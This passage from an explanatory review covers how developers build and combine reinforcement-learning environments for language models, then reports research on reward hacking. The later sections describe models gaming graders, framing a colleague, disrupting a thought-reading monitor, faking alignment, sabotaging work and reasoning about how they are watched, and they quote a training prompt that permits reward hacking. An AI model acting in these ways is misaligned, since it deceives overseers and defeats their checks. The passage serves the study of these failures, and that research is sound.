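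A fixed training budget favours the smaller set, since each of 200 environments gets only 15% as much training as each of 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that there may not have been enough training in some environments. With more compute, the full set might catch up.

The result may also be specific to images. The researchers made text versions of one set of environments and compared one policy trained on the mixture with separate policies trained on one environment each. Mixing lowered the average score from 48.4 to 43.2 with images, but only from 70.4 to 69.5 with text. Corecraft and Agent-World both use text, so conflict between environments may be a minor problem for them.

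Developers can also choose new tasks based on what the policy gets wrong. After the main training, Dong and colleagues had an agent study a 14-billion-parameter policy's failures in a sample of environments and generate tasks to address them. On a test with a Postgres database, the policy's score rose from 29.5% to 36.3% after one round and 38.1% after two. The researchers didn't compare this with the same amount of extra training on ordinary tasks, so the benefit of targeting is uncertain.

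### Varying the software around the model

None of these results separates the effect of a new environment from that of a new harness, because an outside test usually changes both. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Bai, Song and colleagues changed only the harness. They divided it into five parts: the standing instructions, the tools' names and formats, the presentation of results, the handling of long histories, and the required working procedure. They wrote three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. In one version of the tools, for example, every tool has a meaningless name and is mixed with decoys that do nothing.

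They trained on only 18 of these. Every version of one part had to appear equally often with every version of each other part. Any two parts have 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of versions, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. By a theorem about such designs, it must also be at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11. Eighteen is the smallest number of harnesses that meets both conditions, and each pair appears twice.

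The researchers trained the policy on each task with two similar harnesses. They tested it on 18 combinations it hadn't seen and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which they had not built and did not use in training. The table gives the results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one set of general office and file tasks.

| Harness in the test | Trained with one harness | Trained with 18 harnesses |
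|---|---|---|
| The original one | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| 18 unseen combinations | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 49.6 |

The policy trained with one harness lost almost 12 points when only the harness changed, about as much as GLM 4.6 gained on Corecraft's held-out tasks. Training with 18 harnesses nearly eliminated the loss and lowered the score with the original harness by 0.19 points. The improvement was smaller with Claude Code, which was entirely new to the policy, whereas the unseen combinations reused parts that had appeared separately in training.

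Training with one harness can even fail to help a model when it uses another. On a test of harder professional work, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 6.8 with Claude Code. It scored 5.8 after GRPO training with one harness and 14.8 after training with 18. A buyer who tested the model trained with one harness only in Claude Code would have concluded that the tasks had no training value.

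Choosing harnesses well again helped more than using many. With the 4-billion-parameter model and an equal training budget, training on the chosen 18 harnesses beat training on all 243, even though the 243 included the harnesses in the test. Training on three harnesses that together covered every version of every part gave a score of 48.8 on unseen combinations, compared with 37.3 for one harness, 47.9 for a random 18 and 52.8 for the chosen 18. Most of the benefit therefore came from a few well-chosen variations, which take much less work to produce than new environments.

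These findings suggest that GLM 4.6's gains of 2.0 to 7.4 points on outside tests after Corecraft training may understate how much it learned about the work itself. It trained with one set of 23 tools, and the outside tests used other tools and software, which could have hidden some of the improvement.

### Comparing hand-built and synthetic environments

Two studies come close to the comparison that Corecraft lacks. Each trained the same models on material made by people and on material made by software, but neither used tasks that professionals wrote from their own work.

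In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. One training set had 55,000 questions from two human-curated collections, with Wikipedia articles to search. The other had about 55,000 questions about invented people, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" A program generated the people, their articles, the questions and the exact answers without using a language model. The researchers kept the rest of the training the same and ran it twice for each of four small models.

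Training on the human-curated questions worked better on tests from the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia. On newer tests, that lead shrank for every model and disappeared for the two Qwen models. Although the artificial questions bore little resemblance to real documents, training on them raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, one of the older tests, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, a newer and harder one.

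Kabra and colleagues think that real articles let a model rely on memorised facts, while fictional ones force it to search. They checked this with two versions of a test, one about real things and one with invented names. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.0 points higher on the real version than on the invented one. After training on fictional people, it scored 1.5 points lower on the real version than on the invented one. But the gap only narrowed from 4.8 to 3.8 points for a Llama model, and it widened from 7.0 to 8.4 for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so the explanation fits the Qwen models best.

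Generated tasks can also contain shortcuts. When the researchers added conditions about people's attributes to the questions, the policy learned to put the whole question into one search, because a rare attribute was enough to find the right article. It stopped breaking questions into steps, and its results on real questions got worse. An expert reviewer might have noticed the shortcut, but builders of expert environments also report having to find and block shortcuts.

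Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three sources of puzzles and games in *SPADE*. The first, RLVE, is a set of 400 environments that researchers programmed by hand. The second is a set that the model being trained wrote before training began. The third is their own method, SPADE, in which the model keeps writing new environments throughout training.

SPADE also trains the model to write useful environments. For each one, the model writes a hint, then plays with and without it. Its reward as a designer depends partly on

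$$r_D = \bar r(\text{with hint}) - \bar r(\text{without hint})$$

where each r̄ is an average score. In one puzzle about audio settings, the averages were 0.65 and 0.30, so r_D was 0.35. An impossible puzzle earns nothing because the hint doesn't help, and neither does one that the model can already solve. The designer also earns a bonus for puzzles that the model wins about half the time.

The table shows the average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning puzzles, after the same number of training steps.

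| Training environments | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Model-written, fixed | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Hand-built (RLVE) | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| Model-written during training (SPADE) | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

The hand-built environments beat the fixed model-written ones at all three model sizes, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The difference may not come only from who wrote them, because RLVE also adjusts its difficulty as the policy improves and the fixed set doesn't. SPADE's lead over RLVE suggests that keeping tasks at the right difficulty may matter more than having a person write them. But part of SPADE's large lead with the 30-billion-parameter model comes from RLVE lowering that model's scores on two mathematics competitions by about four points each.

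SPADE still depends on human writing. The model bases its puzzles on passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Its environments scored 0.68 out of 1 on a measure of variety when it used these passages and 0.04 when it didn't.

The method also worked with simulated office-style tools, but Liu and colleagues had no hand-built set to compare it with. The 30-billion-parameter policy gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, whose tasks closely resemble the generated ones, 5.7 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and 3.6 on τ²-Bench. The researchers conclude that gains are larger when the test is more like the training tasks. The 8-billion-parameter policy's gains ranked the three tests in the same order, but the smallest policy improved more on BFCL than on ACEBench-Agent.

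No published experiment seems to have compared an expert-built workplace with a synthetic one. A developer could run one by keeping Corecraft's database and tools and training two copies of the same model, one on the experts' tasks and the other on tasks that a language model wrote for the same company. Training on equal numbers of tasks would show whether experts write better ones. A buyer would also want a comparison at equal spending, because the experts' tasks could be better one for one and still be the worse purchase. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, 1,000 expert tasks cost $200,000 to $2 million, which would pay for far more than 1,000 synthetic ones.

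## How developers combine many environments into one model

A developer may have a simulated shop, thousands of programming tasks, a set of maths problems and rubrics for medical questions, but customers want one model that handles everything. Training on any of these changes the same weights, so training in one environment can undo what the model learned in another. Suppose the shop's refund tasks reward checking with the customer before acting, while the programming tasks reward finishing the job without asking questions. A model trained on refunds and then on programming may stop checking with customers. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also develops language models, calls this the "see-saw" effect.

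The most detailed public accounts of the problem come from Chinese companies that release their models' weights. The largest developers, which publish little about their environments, may use other methods. The Chinese companies are also assessing their own products, and they usually change the architecture, data and training together, so it is rarely clear which change improved a score.

### Mixing, stages and specialists

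The most direct solution is to mix tasks from every domain in each training batch, so that the model practises every skill regularly. Tasks with different graders can share a batch because GRPO compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same task. The developer has to decide how much of the batch each domain gets and have all the environments ready at the same time.

Training in stages is easier to organise. A developer might train on reasoning first, then on tool use and then on conversation, adjusting the settings for each. But later stages can erode earlier skills. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5, reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that these losses can accumulate. To repair them, the company added a final stage in which the model learned from copies of itself saved at earlier stages, using tasks from those stages.

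A developer can also train a separate copy of the model for each domain. Training one of these specialists can't damage another's skills, and different teams can work on them in parallel. The developer then has to combine the specialists' skills in a single model, usually by distillation, which means training a student model to behave like one or more teachers. Most developers combine these approaches.

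### DeepSeek-V3.2

For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained specialist models for writing, general questions and six other areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. Each specialist started from the same base model and was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated examples to train the final model. DeepSeek then used GRPO to train the final model on reasoning, tool use and general requests together, to avoid the forgetting that training in stages can cause.

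DeepSeek says that copying the specialists left the model only marginally behind them and that the mixed training effectively closed the gap, but it gives no figures for either claim. The closest available comparison is with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained only on reasoning. It scored 99.2 on a February 2025 mathematics competition, against 92.5 for the general model, and 88.7 against 83.3 on a set of programming problems. These differences can't be attributed to merging alone, because DeepSeek also let the variant write longer answers. The variant used about 27,000 tokens per competition problem, against 19,000 for the general model, and DeepSeek says the general model also improves when it relaxes the length limit.

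The general model also trained on about 85,000 tasks that involve tools.

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Language models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Built by a language model | Language models |

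For general tool use, DeepSeek had an agent start with a category such as travel planning, collect data and write tools for using it. The agent then wrote a simple task, a solution and a program to check the solution, and made the task harder step by step. One task was to plan a three-day trip with no repeated hotels or restaurants and a food budget that depended on the price of the second night's hotel. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. The method favours tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. It would leave out much of the work that developers hire professionals to judge, because that work is hard to check.

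To see whether practice in these environments transfers, DeepSeek trained the model from before reinforcement learning on only the general tool tasks. Its scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use, τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, though DeepSeek shows the gains only in a chart. Reinforcement learning on code and search alone didn't improve results on the same tests. That result comes from an earlier release, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so the training tasks may not be the only difference.

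By contrast, according to a chart in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments also improved the company's model at other kinds of tool use, mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi used about five times as many coding tasks as DeepSeek, which might explain the different results, but the models and the rest of their training differed too.

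### One signal per token

MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, first learned from example answers. Xiaomi then used reinforcement learning to train specialists in areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety. To combine them, it used on-policy distillation. The student attempts a task, and the teacher for that domain calculates how likely it would have been to write each token that the student wrote. Training minimises

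$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\mu_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t\,A_t\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{T(x)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{task}}$$

Here θ stands for the student's weights and 𝔼 for an average over tasks x from the training set D and the student's attempts y. An attempt has |y| tokens, and y_t is the token that follows y_{<t}. π_θ is the probability the student gives that token, and π_T(x) is the probability given by T(x), the teacher for the task's domain. If the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, the logarithm is positive and training makes the token more likely. A_task is the ordinary advantage from a grader, as in GRPO, and α is its weight. During each update, the algorithm treats A_t as a fixed number.

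Developers generate attempts with faster software than they use for training, and the two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same model. The remaining symbols correct for this difference. μ_θ is the student when run in the faster program. The weight w_t is the ratio π_θ/μ_θ for the token, or 0 if that ratio falls outside set limits.

The kettle complaint shows how this differs from giving one reward per attempt. In attempt B, the model opened the order, refunded £53 without reading the rules and correctly told the customer to keep the kettle. If A and B are the only attempts in the group, GRPO gives every token in B an advantage of −1. The table adds invented probabilities for four moments in attempt B, with each moment treated as a single token and α set to 0.

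| Moment in attempt B | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Distillation signal | GRPO signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the order | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 | −1 |
| Starts a refund without opening the rules | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1 |
| Enters £53 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 | −1 |
| Says to keep the kettle | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.69 | −1 |

Distillation discourages the two mistakes and encourages the other steps, without anyone having to label them. It also works when every attempt fails, since it doesn't depend on differences between scores. Zhipu points out that this removes the need for a large group of attempts for each task.

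Copying a specialist's examples, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did, also provides a signal for every token. But the examples cover only situations the specialist got into, so the student may never see how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation uses the student's own attempts, so it also covers the situations those mistakes lead to.

If α is 0, the student can be no better than its teacher, because the loss is lowest when the two give identical probabilities. The refunds manager's rubric affects the student only through the teacher, unless the developer also includes a grader's reward. If the teacher learned to open the rules just to earn two points, the student will learn that habit too.

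The signal for £53 also doesn't show that the teacher would have entered £38. A developer can supply that information by comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible token. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek did this for its next model, DeepSeek-V4, using more than ten teachers. That model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), so comparing them all takes far more data than checking one token at each position.

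*Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes an engineering model with four specialist teachers, has a cheaper version. It compares only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and treats all the others as one:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{v\in S_t} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + (1-m_T)\log\frac{1-m_T}{1-m_S}$$

S_t is the set of 32 tokens, p(v) and q(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v, and m_T and m_S are the total probabilities they give to the set. Suppose the set contains only two amounts. The teacher gives £38 a probability of 0.90 and £53 a probability of 0.02, while the student gives them 0.30 and 0.60. The loss is 0.99 − 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.90. The 0.99 term comes from £38, the right amount, so training now pushes the student directly towards it.

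### What MiMo-V2-Flash gained and lost

Xiaomi ran 12 tests on the student before and after distillation and compared its scores with those of the best teacher for each test. If no specialist beat the starting student, the table lists the student as its own best teacher. These are eight of the results.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
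| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Customer service with tools (τ²-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 84.9 | 84.9 (itself) | 84.3 |
| Difficult requests (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

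The student beat its best teacher on eight of the 12 tests, usually by less than two points. Xiaomi's own table shows losses in software repair, creative writing and web search, which contradicts the company's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. The 0.8-point loss in software repair could be chance, since it amounts to four of that test's 500 tasks, but the other two losses are larger.

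The clearest sign of interference is in creative writing, where the student scored 3.9 points lower than it had before. In web search it improved, but it closed only 2.9 points of the 9.2-point gap with its teacher, which had learned from examples and not by reinforcement learning. Xiaomi says in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a later model, that teachers of this kind may have little experience of the situations a student reaches after many wrong turns. This may explain the web search result, since a long search can include many wrong turns, though Xiaomi doesn't make the connection.

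*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a paper on models that handle several kinds of media, says that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 uses a frozen copy of the student as a safeguard. The copy serves as the teacher for prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs. Xiaomi's method for MiMo-V2-Flash already allowed the student to be its own teacher, so having that option doesn't by itself prevent losses.

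The 12 tests can't show damage to skills they don't cover, such as judging when a patient needs urgent care. Xiaomi's comparison of distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning uses only two tests, one in mathematics and one in programming.

### MiMo-V2.6, a single mixed run

By October 2026 Xiaomi had changed its approach. It trained MiMo-V2.6 on all its main domains in one reinforcement learning run, then used distillation to add skills that are hard to grade. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and following information in long contexts 3%. Each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. The run cost $2.6 million for the larger version of the model, which has about a trillion parameters. Grading accounted for 12.7% of that, or roughly $330,000.

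These shares are hard to maintain. Across 25 sources of tasks, the average time for an attempt varied by a factor of 66, so short tasks would fill the batch if the software simply took whatever finished first. Xiaomi also discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. If a source should supply B groups per step and a share r of its groups survives this filter, the software has to generate

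$$m = \frac{B}{r}$$

groups. For example, cybersecurity's 4% comes to about 63 groups per step. If only a quarter of them survive, the software must generate 252. It also starts more attempts for slow sources, so that they can keep up.

During the run, the larger version's score on DeepSWE, the coding benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Its scores for office work, visual design and cybersecurity also rose overall. Mixing didn't prevent progress in these four areas, all of which were part of the training. The final results don't include a creative writing test, so it's unclear whether Xiaomi avoided the earlier loss. The previous large model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, but the difference can't be attributed to mixing alone because Xiaomi also changed the earlier training, the optimisation algorithm, the environments and the grading.

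The run also supports Bai and colleagues' finding that training with varied harnesses helps. Xiaomi trained with several simple harnesses and tested the model in three others, including Claude Code. The average coding score in those three rose from about 50% to 66%.

For the distillation stage, Xiaomi added domains where it couldn't design a reliable reward, such as long game-development projects and scientific research. Some teachers learned from other models' demonstrations. To keep the student from drifting into situations outside these teachers' training, the software starts the student partway through a demonstration, lets it write one turn and has the teacher score that turn. A demonstration with 20 turns provides 20 starting points.

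Xiaomi doesn't report scores from immediately before and after this stage. On DeepSWE, the larger version scored 72.6 at the end of reinforcement learning and 71.9 in the final results, while the smaller one rose from 65.7 to 67.9. Distillation therefore seems to have done little harm to coding, but these figures don't show how much it helped in the new domains.

For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta put distillation before reinforcement learning, training a small model on token-by-token feedback from a single larger model, Muse Spark. Meta reports that reinforcement learning consistently gave better results after this step than when it came straight after training the model to copy examples. With only one teacher, though, the method passes on skills that the larger model already combines and doesn't have to reconcile several specialists.

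Developers haven't settled on one approach. Xiaomi moved from separate specialists towards a mixed training run, while DeepSeek reportedly used more than ten teacher models for DeepSeek-V4. Finding out which works better would require training the same model both ways with the same tasks and computing budget, and nobody seems to have published that comparison. The answer may also depend on the domains, since mixing did much more harm with images than with text in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

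### Where human judgment enters

People's work appears in all three of the main reports, but little of it resembles the expert-written tasks that Mercor and Surge AI sell.

| Model | What people supplied | What language models supplied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Software problems and fixes from GitHub | Search questions; general environments, tasks and checks |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Software problems from GitHub; questions from programming forums; web pages | Search questions; tool environments; requests based on the web pages |
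| MiMo-V2.6 | Employees' programming requests; confirmed security faults; tasks from data vendors | Tests for the employees' requests; office environments, tasks and rubrics |

Most of the human contributions were by-products of other work, such as programmers reporting faults on GitHub to get them fixed. The SWE-Gym audit showed that the resulting tests are often too strict. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi looked for faulty tests by having an agent attempt each coding task four times. A second agent judged whether each attempt was correct and compared its verdict with the test results. Tasks where the two disagreed went for further review.

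The office tasks came from a survey of common professional work, which Xiaomi condensed into seed tasks. One agent used these to write the actual tasks and yes-or-no criteria, and another revised criteria that were too strict or too lenient. An accountant's standards could therefore influence the model through a seed task or a document in the environment, even if no accountant read the rubric. Experts may have written some of the vendors' tasks, but Xiaomi doesn't say how many.

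DeepSeek and Xiaomi also used rubrics for open-ended requests in their earlier models, but didn't say who wrote them. Experts may have written some of the rubrics, so the table can't show that these companies worked without experts.

Developers also use judgment to set the mix of tasks. Xiaomi gave coding 17 times as many tasks as cybersecurity, but reports no experiments with other proportions.

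## What models learn when a grader can be cheated

If a faulty environment rewards a habit, the model could carry that habit into other work. Many coding tasks have lenient tests, and models can exploit weak rubric graders, so large training runs probably reward some cheating.

Suppose the program that checks refunds in the simulated shop has a gap, and the policy learns to make the records look right without paying anyone. The cheating could stay in the simulation, because a real shop won't have the same gap. The policy could also learn to look for gaps wherever a program checks its work, such as in bookkeeping. Or it could become less honest in general and tell customers that refunds are on their way when they aren't. Experiments have produced all three results, but the last has been the hardest to reproduce.

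### From one cheat to others

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train models on short conversations in which an assistant games the grading of a harmless task. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. In an invented example, the assistant stuffs an essay with the keywords that a grader counts. The trained models cheated more on unfamiliar tasks too, including more realistic ones.

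Some of them also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to grading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) count this among several cases of emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows narrow training. Researchers first saw it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

How far cheating spreads depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on one set of exploits for coding graders and tested them on others. OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS models cheated more on the new exploits whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

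In these experiments the researchers chose the cheating examples, but a developer can include some in the fine-tuning data by accident, because an attempt that fools the grader looks successful. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a model learned to cheat when such attempts made up only 1% of its fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task.

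### Anthropic's study of its own environments

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) is the best-known evidence of a wider change. "Production" in the title means the coding environments came from Anthropic's real training of Claude models.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how Anthropic prepared the model. Anthropic started with a pre-trained model and gave it information about the exploits in one of two ways. In the document version, the model was trained further on synthetic documents about the exploits, mixed with ordinary text in some runs, and then briefly on transcripts of earlier coding work. In the prompted version, the instructions for each task described the exploits. Anthropic then trained the model with reinforcement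 learning in environments that the company knew to be vulnerable.

After the models had learned to cheat, they misbehaved in unrelated tests. In one test, the model is a trading assistant that can expand its role if it invents a compliance violation by a colleague. In another, it learns that its employer is about to install a monitor that reads the model's thoughts, and the researchers check whether it tries to interfere. The models also faked agreement with their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work.

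Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider change. Two other countermeasures left the cheating in place and tried to limit its effects. The first was ordinary safety training on people's preferences about chat-style conversations. Dubiński and colleagues report that this removed the misbehaviour from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acts through tools. Most of the new office environments teach this kind of agentic work.

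The second, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that the shortcuts were allowed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%. It didn't work when Anthropic added the permission to finished attempts and then fine-tuned a model on them, so a developer can't count on making old cheating attempts safe to train on by rewriting their instructions. Anthropic has nonetheless adopted inoculation during reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

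### Repeating the study with open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models because outsiders can't use Claude's weights or Anthropic's environments. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on competition programming problems, leaving three exploits open. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as following the required format.

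The researchers wrote about 70,000 synthetic documents for the document version. In the prompted version, the instructions described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in most of the prompted runs. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The table shows how often some of the cheating models misbehaved. The prompted runs are among the most misaligned of their kind.

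| Model | Source of knowledge about the exploits | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
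| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |

The model in the first run learned more than a programming trick, since it framed a colleague in 65% of trials. But that test accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the run's average, so the change was much narrower than the one Anthropic described. The two Olmo 7B runs differed by 26 points on the same test, although only the random seed had changed.

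As a baseline, the researchers also trained models in the same environments with the exploits closed. In the document version, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its baseline. The result for Olmo 7B is less clear because its baseline also drifted towards misalignment. When the researchers accidentally combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and its misalignment score fell.

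These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues found that, on open models, the original grading counted gibberish and confusion as misaligned, so they switched to a stricter grader that checks for clearly bad intent. Open models may also be less prone to this kind of change. Fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first produced emergent misalignment, raised its average by only about four points.

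Another possible reason is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a higher penalty, the model more often reasoned towards an honest solution but then submitted a cheat. Golechha and colleagues suspect that such cheating is closer to a memorised reflex and so affects the model's character less. They tested this in only a few runs.

### Did the set-up produce the result?

The main objection to Anthropic's study is that the researchers gave the model both knowledge of the exploits and the opportunity to use them. The experiment can therefore show what happens after a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training teaches a model to cheat.

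The documents may also cause some of the misalignment themselves. Golechha and colleagues found that training on them made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B significantly more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, though Anthropic had found no such effect in its own model. The prompted version avoids this problem, but in the British replication, at least, the policy could cheat only by ignoring an explicit ban, so the reward may have taught it to disobey instructions as well as to exploit tests.

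Golechha and colleagues defend the design as realistic. Anthropic changed little about normal training, and they point out that documents about reward hacking could easily enter a model's pre-training data, or may already have done so. This answers the complaint about knowledge well, since such exploits are now a common subject of published research. The opportunity is realistic too, because lenient tests are common enough that a developer doesn't have to look for them. But neither point shows that a model would find and repeat the exploits often enough to change its wider behaviour.

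Evidence from training without such help is mostly reassuring so far. In informal experiments, open models that had to discover exploits for themselves came to cheat routinely but showed almost no wider misalignment. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines part of the real training of its o3 model, before any safety training. The researchers ran two of Anthropic's tests and found no misaligned answers. But successful cheating was very rare during that training, so the result is little evidence of what frequent cheating would do.

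During the same training, however, o3 reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded or monitored, and it sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. On tests of alignment, the share of attempts in which it said it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI calls reasoning about oversight from outside the scenario "metagaming". It isn't cheating, and a policy may learn it even in a sound environment, because knowing how a grader works also helps it earn reward honestly.

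### Why permission could limit the spread

One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) explicitly permits reward hacking. It states that the developer wants to find weaknesses in its environments and adds, "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

Anthropic's explanation, as Dubiński and colleagues summarise it, is that models learn in pre-training to associate cheating with other bad conduct. Rewarding a model for a forbidden shortcut therefore strengthens both the shortcut and the kind of character that would take it. Permitting the shortcut during training breaks this association. In the same way, a shop assistant who fools the till is stealing if she does it in secret, but doing her job if her manager asked her to try. After training, the developer removes the permission and gives the model ordinary instructions.

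Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a similar idea with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. Some of the training prompts asked for such solutions. With two of the four prompts, the model later wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It seems to have learned the programming language and the answer format without learning to cheat.

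A member of that project suggests a different explanation in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about the work. They suggest that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training does not push it further towards cheating. The loss for supervised fine-tuning shows how this could work. Suppose a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 1% under normal instructions and 90% when told to cheat. The loss for copying that answer falls from −log 0.01 = 4.6 to −log 0.90 = 0.11, so there is far less to correct.

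Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that made the untrained model misbehave more also tended to protect it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. That fits the second explanation. But in the fifth case, the Qwen model, none of the prompts produced cheating before training, and some still worked well. The method is also sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" at the start of one instruction made it much less effective.

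Putting the message in documents instead may not work, because *Shallow Beliefs* reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect against misalignment from reward hacking.

### What permission leaves behind

A less welcome explanation is that the model ties whatever it learns to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) show in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep learned behaviour from appearing when the prompt is absent. This can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones in the coding experiment of Wichers and colleagues. Still, a model may pass a test only because the test left out the prompt that triggers the behaviour.

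Dubiński and colleagues looked for such triggers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on security. The model then answered unrelated questions normally, but when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned on average. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

Training methods closer to Anthropic's left weaker triggers for misalignment. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give deliberately wrong trivia answers under a prompt that asked for them. When that prompt was present, 11.6% of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Prompts that only resembled the training prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. In an experiment with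 DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples also weakened the trigger. Anthropic's models wrote their own attempts and reasoned first, which may explain part of Anthropic's success, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

They also found that mixing good data with bad can hide the problem. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for a code-like format. A developer who trains on many environments at once is mixing data in much the same way. If a few programming environments reward cheating, tests in a chat window may miss the problem, and the developer would need tests that look like those environments.

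Permitting models to cheat during reinforcement learning has had mixed results outside Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different prompts, and the runs that allowed or requested cheating showed the most misalignment in the monitor and colleague tests, the opposite of what Anthropic found. Each prompt had only one run, and a drift penalty may have reduced the effect. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), permission reduced cheating only partially and inconsistently. The average cheating rate ranged from 23% to 45% across four conditions, with large variation within each. Permission seems better suited to limiting the spread of cheating than to stopping it.

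### Cheating by finished models

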